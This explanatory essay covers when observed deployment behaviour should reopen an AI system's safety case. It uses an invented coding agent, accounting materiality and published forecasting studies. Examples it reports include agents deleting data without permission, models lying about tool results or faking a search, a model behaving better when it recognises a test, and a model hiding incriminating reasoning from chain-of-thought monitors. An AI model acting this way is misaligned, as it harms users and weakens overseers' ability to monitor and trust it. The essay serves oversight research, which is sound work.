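# Deciding When Deployment Observations Should Reopen an AI System's Safety Case

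## What a safety case claims and what it means to reopen one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and it has since spread to the automotive industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety. A developer usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to put a product into service. A reviewer checks it for flaws, and then a board or a regulator decides. More recently, researchers have adapted the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

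Safety cases are widely used, but Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, found little empirical evidence on whether they improve safety. They report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, while critics complain of false assurance. A further difficulty for AI is that the developer makes the argument before release, and much of it concerns what the system will do afterwards. Observed behaviour always differs somewhat from what the developer expected, so someone has to judge whether a given difference is noise or a sign that the argument no longer holds.

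### Premises, evidence and defeaters

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the objective, the scope, the evidence and the argument. The objective defines "safe enough". In an illustrative sketch, they treat a system as unacceptable if its yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. The scope lists the conditions under which the argument holds (the model, its safeguards, who can use it, and for how long). The evidence might include test results and reports from red teams, people the developer pays to make the system misbehave. The argument connects the evidence to the objective through a hierarchy of claims, and any claim on which the conclusion depends is a premise.

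In an invented example, a company wants to release a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for a user with little supervision. One harm it could do is delete files or wipe a database without permission. From its tests, the company predicts 2 unauthorised destructive actions per 100,000 sessions. Its analysis of the likely damage shows that the conclusion "safe enough" holds up to a rate of 4 per 100,000. The gap between those two rates is the margin. After release, monitors review 200,000 sessions a week, so the company expects 4 events a week, and the limit is an average of 8. For now, the example assumes that the monitors catch every event.

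The predicted rate is one premise. The company would need others, such as that users can restore from backups most of what the agent destroys, and the conclusion depends on all of them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a seven-component fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. Reaching 95% confidence in the fragment's overall claim required 99.3% confidence in every component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Doubt about a single premise can therefore be enough to put a whole conclusion in question. The arithmetic assumes that the components are independent and that the argument needs each one; a case with several separate lines of support for the same claim might need less confidence in each.

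Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give the example of a small drone whose safety case includes the claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is the possibility of unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. Defeaters can strike in different places, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts them by target:

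- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim false. For the coding agent, that could be a month of weekly counts around 15.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Perhaps the agent could tell the company's test environment from a real one and took more care there.
- An undercutting defeater leaves the premises alone and attacks the step to the conclusion. The rate may still be 2 per 100,000, but if customers have begun connecting the agent to databases that thousands of people share, the old rate no longer implies the old amount of harm.

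The vocabulary is not quite settled. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), for example, uses "undercutting" for evidence too weak to justify the confidence a claim requires. But where a defeater applies matters more than what it is called. A deployment observation bears on a safety case when it supplies a defeater, and the last of the coding-agent examples would not show up in a weekly count.

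### Why the argument contains predictions

A developer has to decide whether to release an AI system before seeing any evidence from the release, so it has to forecast. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) includes this forecast in its definition of a safety case, in which the developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a threshold, such as 0.1%, during a "deployment window", the period for which the system will run. The paper's standard argument that a system is too weak to do serious harm includes the premise that it will remain too weak during that window, even as it learns or as people modify it. Tests before release only partly support such a premise, because users may together spend far more effort than the testers did on finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. The model may also change. *A Structured Approach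 to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications run on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice.

A prediction about bad events is separate from the confidence it deserves. Barrett, Fox and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecast. A forecaster says tomorrow will be sunny, and past records show that such forecasts fail one time in twenty, so this one deserves 95% confidence. In the coding-agent case, the forecast is "no more than 4 per 100,000", and the company's confidence in the reasoning behind it is a separate quantity. The company predicted about four destructive actions a week, so a single one doesn't usually refute the prediction. Even a week with none would be a deviation, meaning a difference between predicted and observed behaviour.

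Managers have long faced a similar decision. Suppose a factory budgets 10 dollars of material per unit, but the month-end ledger shows 10.60. Accountants call the 60-cent difference a variance. The manager can ignore it or investigate. Investigating takes staff time and may find only ordinary fluctuations in scrap and prices, but ignoring the variance is expensive if a machine is slowly going out of adjustment. Accountants and quality engineers developed thresholds, limits and cost models for deciding which variances to investigate.

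Applying those tools to AI safety cases is reasoning by analogy, not a published result. The analogy is weak in at least one way, because a ledger records nearly all the spending, already in money, whereas monitors can miss a destructive action and nobody knows in advance how much harm it will do.

### Noticing, investigating, restricting, reopening

Suppose the monitors count 9 destructive actions in one week. Four different acts can follow, and it is easy to blur them.

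The first step is noticing, which means someone compares the 9 with the expected 4 and records a deviation of 5. This requires both a monitor and a written prediction, and it doesn't change the agent's status. It also requires checking for missing data. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends that a monitor distinguish three states of a condition (established, violated and unknown), with missing or stale data counting as unknown. If the coding agent's monitors went down for three days, a count of 2 that week shouldn't reassure anyone, because the monitors may have missed some events.

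Investigating means looking for the cause of a deviation while the safety case still stands. The agent keeps running and the company keeps relying on the safety case's argument. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe an incident team that learns of a jailbreak on social media and goes back to the safety case from the time of release to see whether the existing safeguards are enough. By the definitions used here, that team is investigating and has not withdrawn anything.

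During the investigation, the company might restrict the system as a precaution, for example by making the agent ask for confirmation before every deletion. The reason not to wait for the findings is that a weekly count can't stop a deletion that happens between counts. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* makes the general point that detection and prevention are different obligations, and that evidence that a condition held at the last check doesn't show that it held through the next action. The paper's possible responses include reducing capabilities, asking for human intervention and switching to a controller certified for a wider range of conditions, and it asks designers to justify whichever response they choose. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardening the faulty safeguard first and treats restricted access as the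 extreme case. Restricting the agent doesn't imply that the original argument was wrong, but confirmation prompts will lower the count, so the following weeks will reveal little about the unrestricted agent.

Reopening the case means no longer relying on it, or on one of its premises, until someone has reassessed it. Until then, nobody in the company may cite the suspended part as a reason to keep the agent on sale or offer it to new customers. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues recommend a strict version, in which outside auditors monitor continuously and revoke a system's certification immediately if evidence invalidates the original case. A milder version would suspend the premise about the rate but keep the one about backups.

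Reopening a safety case does not mean the system has been found dangerous. But it is hard to reopen a case and carry on as before under the starting assumption, described by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, that a system is unsafe unless its developer has argued convincingly otherwise. If a company suspends a necessary premise and leaves the agent running unchanged, it no longer has a justification for running it. A developer that reopens a case must therefore decide whether to restrict the system, though it can also restrict a system without reopening the case.

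The four acts can happen in a different order, and some may not happen at all. If the supplier replaces the underlying model and the case's scope covered only the old one, the company should reopen the case even if there has been no deviation. Keeping the acts separate also has a practical benefit, because a team that expects every unusual count to put the whole release in question has a motive to stop counting.

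### False alarms and missed changes

The number of rare events varies from week to week by chance. An agent whose underlying rate is still 2 per 100,000 can take 7 destructive actions in a week, and one whose rate has already doubled can take 5. Investigating when the rate hasn't changed is a false alarm, and failing to investigate when it has is a missed change.

Changing the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely. If the company investigates every week with 5 or more events, it will investigate many ordinary weeks, but if it waits for 12, it will miss a doubled rate most of the time. No threshold eliminates both errors, although more sessions or more weeks of data can reduce both. Where to set the threshold depends partly on the consequences of each error, which the accounting models cover.

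The 8 in the example is the average weekly count the company would see if the true rate were exactly at the limit of 4 per 100,000. It is not such a threshold. A single week's count could be 8 when the true rate is below the limit, or 6 when the rate is at or above it. The two errors also do not correspond directly to harm. An investigation that finds a real rise from 2 to 2.5 per 100,000 was not a false alarm, even though the safety case's conclusion still holds.

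### What the safety-case literature asks for

People who write about AI safety cases broadly agree that a case should include triggers for reassessment, whether or not the law requires updates. Buhl, Sett and colleagues want developers to compare the predicted success rate of a technique for refusing harmful requests with its actual rate after release. They also want developers to revise the case at regular intervals or when something like a new jailbreak appears. Gohar and colleagues drew 16 documentation criteria from 46 papers and their own experience. One is a record of monitoring arrangements and re-evaluation triggers for defeaters that remain open.

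*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument rests on the model's weakness at stealth and at understanding its own situation. The reviewers note that a developer will be working to improve many of the underlying skills, because they also make a product useful. They conclude that the case should explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. DeepMind had limited the case to immediate successors within four months, a boundary the reviewers call "informal and not tied to measurable criteria". The reviewers' own triggers are also qualitative: model updates, jumps in capability, changes in the scope of deployment, and new intelligence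 about threats.

Company policy is no more exact. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework states that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praises this commitment but calls for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

The sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues calls for a new safety case once gains from better prompting and supporting software exceed a year's expected progress, or once further training exceeds a buffer of 10% of the original computation. Those limits apply to changes in the system, so the system's behavior alone would not trigger them. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues come closer to a trigger based on behavior. Their developer keeps testing the safeguards after release, feeds the results into a risk model, and must act before the estimated risk passes a threshold T, with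 one month allowed for the correction. They give no value for T and call the month an arbitrary stand-in. Their signal comes mainly from red teams that keep attacking the safeguards, rather than from a count of real incidents like the coding agent's.

There are reasonable grounds to be wary of using numbers to decide when to reopen a safety case. Feakins and colleagues object to an earlier proposal to turn safety-case arguments into hard standards because such standards are rigid, while a safety case should keep changing from the start of development until the system is retired. That objection is weaker when a number is used only to decide when staff should look. Gohar and colleagues raise a concern that is harder to answer, which is that monitoring schemes that prompt updates depend on triggers fixed in advance and cope badly when the context changes. For example, a count of destructive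 actions would miss any other kind of harm that nobody had anticipated.

*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of ways to validate AI agents, reports that most papers on monitoring specify local safeguards but do not connect what the monitors record to the documents that argue for the system's safety. A company like the invented one could therefore find published advice to count destructive actions and to have a trigger for reopening its safety case, but would still have to work out for itself whether 9 destructive actions in a week are enough to reopen it.

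## How predictions about deployed behaviour are made and checked

In the coding-agent example, 9 destructive actions in a week count as a deviation only because the company wrote down "2 per 100,000 sessions" before release. If it had written "the agent rarely deletes files without permission", nobody could say whether 9 contradicted the prediction. The company also has to measure the rate the same way before and after release. If the testers ignored overwritten temporary files but the monitors count them, the number will jump at release even if the agent behaves exactly as it did in testing. The company has to fix both the predicted rate and the measurement procedure before it sees the results, because anyone who adjusts a prediction after the first month can make it fit that month's data.

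Many pre-release tests don't predict how often a model will fail in deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model family released in July 2026, gives scores on conversations that OpenAI picked because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A model that fails 5% of those conversations might fail one ordinary conversation in a thousand or one in a million, depending on how often hard cases come up.

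### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI estimates ordinary rates before a release. The idea is to take real conversations with the current model and see what the new model would have said next. The method, which they call deployment simulation, has five steps:

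1. From recent traffic, the team draws user messages uniformly at random. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message (the "prefix") and throws away the rest.
2. The candidate model writes a new reply to each prefix, in an environment that resembles the real product as closely as the team can manage.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
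4. For every kind of misbehaviour on the list, the team freezes a grader, which here is another language model with fixed written instructions. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

For instance, if a grader flags 20 of 200,000 simulated replies as harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how users would adapt to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

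Williams and colleagues tested their forecasts mainly on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. They forecast how often 20 categories of behaviour would occur. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of misaligned conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned. They also made after-the-fact forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, leaving out enterprise accounts, traffic from outside developers' software and the Codex coding product, so the rates describe only part of what the models did.

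A clean comparison is hard to get even with a procedure like this. The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March, before the release, but then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so it made the new forecasts without knowing the results. OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but reported in July that it had since changed the simulation too much to compare them fairly with what happened.

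### How close the forecasts came

To compare a forecast with an outcome, Williams and colleagues mostly use the symmetric multiplicative error, which is the larger rate divided by the smaller: max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁). In the coding-agent example, 9 destructive actions in 200,000 sessions make a rate of 4.5 per 100,000. Against the forecast of 2, the error is 4.5/2, or 2.25×. If the company had forecast 4.5 and observed 2, the error would be the same. That symmetry is a drawback for a safety case, where an underestimate usually matters more, so it is worth recording the direction as well. (The team also adds half an event to each count, which keeps the ratio finite when a count is zero.)

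OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median forecast error of 1.5×, so the typical forecast was fairly good by this measure. Tail errors were roughly ten times larger.

Among categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5× from one model to the next, the team also correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI also tests with hard prompts, the forecasts were right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 of 13 (54%), though this sample is small. When categories with smaller changes are included, the forecasts were right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16 of 27.

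Across 60 pairs of a misbehaviour category and a model, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence that the forecasts were accurate. Some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others, so a forecaster who knew only which misbehaviours are common would also get a high correlation. Forecasts that were all too low by the same factor could also correlate highly with the observed rates.

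A harder test is whether the simulation beats simply assuming that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, it did not. The team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts. With K flagged replies out of N and a forecast rate p, the score is −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N, and lower is better. The simulation scored better than GPT-5.2's old rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Five of the categories show how varied the results were, with rates per 100,000 replies:

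| Category | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Error of forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

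The simulation predicted the real rate more closely than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. In many categories, GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2, so the old rate was already a good prediction.

The overall verdict also depends heavily on one common category, fabricated facts. Without it, the summed scores would favour the simulation. In the blinded April analysis, the simulation had come out slightly ahead, until the team found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Neither lead was statistically significant.

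A company whose new model closely resembles the old one could reasonably use last month's rate as its prediction. But a no-change forecast can never reveal that the new model is worse, which is the case a developer most needs to catch before release.

### The calculator-hacking miss

The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later audited a simulation of that release and found that the audit would have surfaced the behaviour in advance. By the time of GPT-5.4, they had a grader for it and knew that its rate in GPT-5.2 was 11.0 per 100,000. They forecast that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it roughly tripled to 35.2.

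To find the source of the error, they ran another simulation, possible only after a release, in which GPT-5.4 wrote new replies to prefixes from its own real conversations. Comparing those replies with GPT-5.4's real ones isolates the mismatch between the simulated environment and the real product, since the model and the traffic are the same. Comparing them with the original forecast isolates the effect of changed traffic, since only the source of the prefixes differs. The two effects multiply, so effects in opposite directions can partly cancel and make a poor simulation look accurate.

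The environment accounted for most of the error in calculator hacking, as it did for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5×. The team suspects that the main cause was sampling replies with different software from the live product, a problem it says it has since fixed.

Changes in traffic mattered less, but the prefixes were only a few months old. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, to see whether people without access to private traffic could make similar forecasts. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× using recent private data. OpenAI found that the WildChat forecasts were worst where current use differed most from the old chats, especially for technical and agentic misbehaviour.

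A developer can check part of this before release by simulating a model it has already deployed. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 by comparing GPT-5.5's simulated replies with its real ones. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but not several of those for misaligned behaviour. The check is useful, but a new model might use its tools differently and encounter a mismatch between the simulation and real use that the old model did not.

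### How large a deviation is ordinary

In the coding-agent example, the limit of 4 per 100,000 is only twice the forecast of 2. If the company's forecasts have a median error of 1.5×, an observed rate of 3 would be an ordinary miss and would be little evidence about whether the agent has changed since testing. A rate of 20 would be surprising even with errors of that size. To tell ordinary misses from surprising ones, the company needs a record of its past errors, preferably for each kind of behaviour, because the errors for GPT-5.4 ranged from almost nothing to 21×.

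However, a poor forecasting record makes a deviation less surprising without making the observed rate any safer. The graders found calculator hacking at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 in real traffic, regardless of the simulation's flaws. If the coding agent truly destroys files at a rate of 5 per 100,000, the conclusion of its safety case fails, even if the company's forecasts are often off by that much. Large forecasting errors are a reason to want a wider margin before release, but they don't justify dismissing a rate above the limit afterwards.

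Rates also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within a deployment and found that the median variation was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Among the categories that varied most, the change between models was larger. OpenAI had updated its standing instructions to the models during these periods, so not all of the variation was due to users. A company watching a weekly count can therefore expect some movement even when the model hasn't been replaced, in addition to the chance variation in small counts.

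A close match between the forecast and the observed rate can also mislead, because both depend on the same grader. If the grader misses half of all destructive actions, the forecast and the observed rate can both be 2 when the true rate is 4. A fixed grader may also be more sensitive for one model than for the next. OpenAI's graders for misaligned behaviour read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra puts less incriminating information in its chain of thought than its predecessor did. The same grader could therefore flag fewer of GPT-6 Astra's replies even if the model behaves no better.

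### When the model can recognise the simulation

A forecast of how often a model will misbehave will be too low if the model notices that it is being tested and behaves better. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. The team also searched the model's reasoning for explicit remarks about being in an alignment test. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 1.2% to 26.8% of conventional alignment tests. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

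Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because what they do next depends on files, networks and the results of earlier commands. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the company is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to generate plausible tool responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and read-only network access. They then asked a judge model to pick the real transcript from a pair, one real and one simulated. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

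OpenAI used this approach on a system similar to the invented coding agent. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. A monitor flagged 34 such cases for Astra, or 63 per 100,000 tasks, and 73 for Sol.

Astra showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Some of the improvement could have come from Astra recognising the simulation. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI also cautions that the original traffic came from a mix of models, and it gives more weight to the results from a judge model, which picked Astra's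 simulated transcript as the real one 42.6% of the time. The comparison between the two models seems more reliable than either model's rate, but a safety case that claims "no more than 4 per 100,000" depends on the rate.

### Behaviours too rare to sample

OpenAI says its method works only for behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. New kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to find. With about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues could rule out unlisted kinds of misaligned behaviour only at rates above 2.86 per 100,000, and only by assuming that their audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. At the coding agent's rate of 2 per 100,000, destructive actions would be too rare to rule out this way if nobody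 had thought to look for them.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, tries to extrapolate to rarer events. A prompt that usually gets a refusal may still get a harmful answer once in many attempts, and the paper calls the chance of this the prompt's elicitation probability. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5%. Much of the risk usually comes from the few worst prompts, though, and a large deployment will probably contain worse prompts than the test set did.

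Their method estimates how bad those prompts will be. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let Q(n) be the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large n the relation is roughly a straight line:

log(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, then use the fit to estimate Q(n) for a much larger n. A test with 1,000 prompts can therefore give an estimate for the worst prompt among 100,000.

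A test of this method on Claude models used prompts that sought instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. From at most 1,000 prompts, the method forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Their average error was still large, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler statistical method gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

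Jones and colleagues checked these forecasts against further prompts from the same source. The method assumes that real users' prompts resemble the test prompts. A developer could use it to judge whether a catastrophic answer is likely to occur at all in a large deployment, but it is much too imprecise to support a twofold margin.

### Tying each measurement to a claim

Deployment simulation gives a developer forecasts and fixed graders, but no thresholds. When the GPT-5.6 simulation predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, OpenAI judged that the model still met its "safety bar" but did not state that bar as a rate.

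Engineers working on self-driving cars have concentrated on thresholds. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines one as a measured quantity with a threshold, where comparing the two supports or falsifies a particular claim in the safety case. Under this definition, a number that lacks either a threshold or a claim is only a performance indicator. One example is how smoothly a car corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes.

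The coding agent would need several indicators. One would count destructive actions, with a limit of 4 per 100,000 sessions, to check the premise about their rate. Another would measure the share of failed restores, to check the premise that users can recover most lost files from backups. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the company knows which premise is in doubt.

Checking a prediction against deployment data requires choosing the right amount of data to compare. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometres. When one car has such an incident, someone has to look at the whole fleet's history to see whether the fleet has exceeded that rate.

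Counts of harm also arrive late. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, which record harmful events, from leading indicators, which reveal problems before a severe loss. An unexpected fail-safe activation is a leading indicator. UL 4600 does not accept a set of only lagging indicators. For the coding agent, a leading indicator could be the number of deletions that a permission check blocked. Blocked deletions would probably be more common than completed ones, so a change would show up sooner.

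An indicator needs both a forecast and a threshold. If the agent's rate rose from 0.5 to 3.5 per 100,000, it would stay under the limit of 4, so a threshold alone would not trigger an alarm. Yet a sevenfold rise suggests that the company has misunderstood something about its agent. With only a forecast, the company would notice the rise but have no agreed way to tell whether it mattered.

### Feeding observations back into the argument

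A safety performance indicator shows whether a claim in the safety case has failed. In a dynamic safety case, which Denney, Habli and Pai proposed in 2015, measurements from operation also lead to changes in the argument. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) point out that knowing which claim has failed is not enough to know how much the risk has changed, which they also want to calculate.

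One example is an aircraft that steers itself along the ground using cameras and a neural network. The harm to avoid is running off the side of the runway. One safeguard switches off the neural network when the network loses track of the aircraft's position. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests, so its reliability is initially estimated at 75%. After deployment, the operators relax the safeguard to get more aircraft through, and it fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations. Adding these results to the tests gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%.

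The same observations raise the estimate of how often something obscures the runway markings. When Denney and Pai put both new estimates into their risk model, the probability of running off the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. They call the new probability divided by the old one the risk ratio, here about 1.49. The aircraft stays in the same approved risk category. If the operators then relax a second safeguard, the probability reaches about 24 in 100,000 and exceeds the approved level, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway. Denney and Pai call this gradual loosening "practical drift". They insist that failures must still be counted by the original definition after the operators relax a safeguard, because redefining failure to match the relaxed safeguard would remove the evidence that the risk had risen.

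Pooling old and new results in this way can be slow to reveal a problem in an AI system, because there may be enough test data to outweigh the new results. Suppose the coding agent's forecast came from 1 million test sessions with 20 destructive actions. After a week with 9 in 200,000 sessions, the pooled estimate is 29 in 1.2 million, or 2.4 per 100,000, although that week's own rate was 4.5. If every week were like that, the pooled estimate would take more than 20 weeks to pass the limit of 4. The calculation assumes the underlying rate is constant, so if the agent has changed, the old tests are evidence about a different agent. Denney and Pai suggest following the trend in the risk ratio over time, which would help as long as each new value isn't based mostly on old test data.

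Much of this work remains to be done for frontier AI. Barrett and colleagues calculated how much confidence each part of a safety case needs, but left for further research how to update that confidence from safety performance indicators. Lee and colleagues expect developers to struggle with the volume of live evidence and with the computation needed to revise an argument automatically when a model's behaviour changes. They also note that developers do not yet have common standards for handling this evidence or automating these revisions.

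## Materiality: which deviations could change the conclusion

In one week the coding agent took 9 destructive actions; the company had expected 4. Whether the difference matters depends on how the safety case uses the number. Accountants make a similar judgment when they decide whether an error in a company's accounts is serious enough to correct. If it is, they call it material.

### What "material" means in accounting

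*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) gives the view of staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the accounts of public companies. It addresses a common rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% in a figure such as net income doesn't matter. The staff accept a percentage as a first step, but write that relying on one exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The bulletin describes a company whose errors together overstate net income by 4%, and rejects its managers' and auditor's argument that the errors don't matter because no item is off by more than 5%.

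The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting standards, defines an error as material if correcting it would probably have changed or influenced the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the financial report. An error's size therefore matters only through its effect on someone's decision. A tiny error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in trend or keeps a company within the terms of a loan.

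The bulletin followed a complaint by Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, about companies that deliberately recorded errors within a percentage ceiling and then defended them as too small to matter (FindLaw, *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*).

Unlike an accounting error, a merger under negotiation may never happen, but investors still care about it. Basic Inc. publicly denied that it was negotiating a merger, then later announced one. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the materiality of early merger talks depends on how probable the merger is and how much it would matter to the company. A summary by NYU Law describes this as probability multiplied by magnitude. On that reading, a 10% chance of a deal that would raise the share price by 50% (an expected gain of 5%) counts for more than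 a near-certain contract that would raise it by 1%. The Court set no cut-off and said materiality depends on the facts of each case.

### Putting the observed value into the argument

These definitions suggest, by analogy, that a deviation is material to a safety case if replacing the predicted value with the observed one could overturn the conclusion. The board or regulator that relied on the case to approve the release takes the place of the reasonable person in the accounting definition. This test doesn't come from the safety-case literature. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a related phrase, "materially undermined".

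The company can apply the test in four steps:

1. Find every premise that uses the predicted value.
2. Put in the observed value, measured in the same way, along with the range of values that the data leave plausible.
3. Recalculate each claim that depends on it, up to the conclusion.
4. Compare the result with the limit that the conclusion requires.

Suppose the coding agent's safety case accepts at most 0.4 permanent losses of data per 100,000 sessions. The company expects users to recover 90% of what the agent destroys, so

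permanent losses = rate of destructive actions × share that users cannot recover.

The prediction is 2 × 0.10, or 0.2 losses per 100,000 sessions. The same formula gives the limit of 4 destructive actions, since 0.4 / 0.10 = 4. An observed rate of 3 gives 0.3, so the conclusion holds. A rate of 4.5, as in the week with 9 destructive actions, gives 0.45, so the conclusion fails if that week reflects the true rate.

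Many safety cases contain little arithmetic. Google DeepMind's argument about scheming, for example, depends on the model being weak at stealth. If a deployed model hid a mistake from a user, there would be no rate to replace, so someone would have to rewrite the premise as "the model can sometimes conceal what it did" and judge whether the original reviewers would still accept the next step. A developer making that judgment about its own product has an interest in the answer. If nobody predicted a harm, the developer has no premise to rewrite, so unpredicted harms need a different kind of trigger.

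The SEC staff's list of circumstances is useful because it covers errors that look harmless when you consider only the total. The right-hand column below gives possible counterparts for the invented agent.

| What can make a small accounting error material | Possible counterpart for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| It turns a loss into a profit | The observed rate is 4.1 per 100,000, just past the limit |
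| It masks a change in a trend | Deletions of scratch files fall while deletions of databases rise, so the total stays flat |
| It concerns an important part of the business | Nearly all the extra deletions happen at hospitals |
| It increases managers' pay | The release team earns a bonus if the count stays below the limit |
| It conceals an unlawful transaction | The agent deletes a log and then denies it |

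### A significant change can be immaterial

Suppose the agent's true rate of destructive actions rises from 2 to 3 per 100,000 sessions. The average weekly count goes from 4 to 6, which is hard to see in any one week. But after six months the monitors have reviewed 5.2 million sessions and would find about 156 destructive actions, compared with the 104 expected at the old rate. If the rate hadn't changed, the chance of a count that high would be about one in a million.

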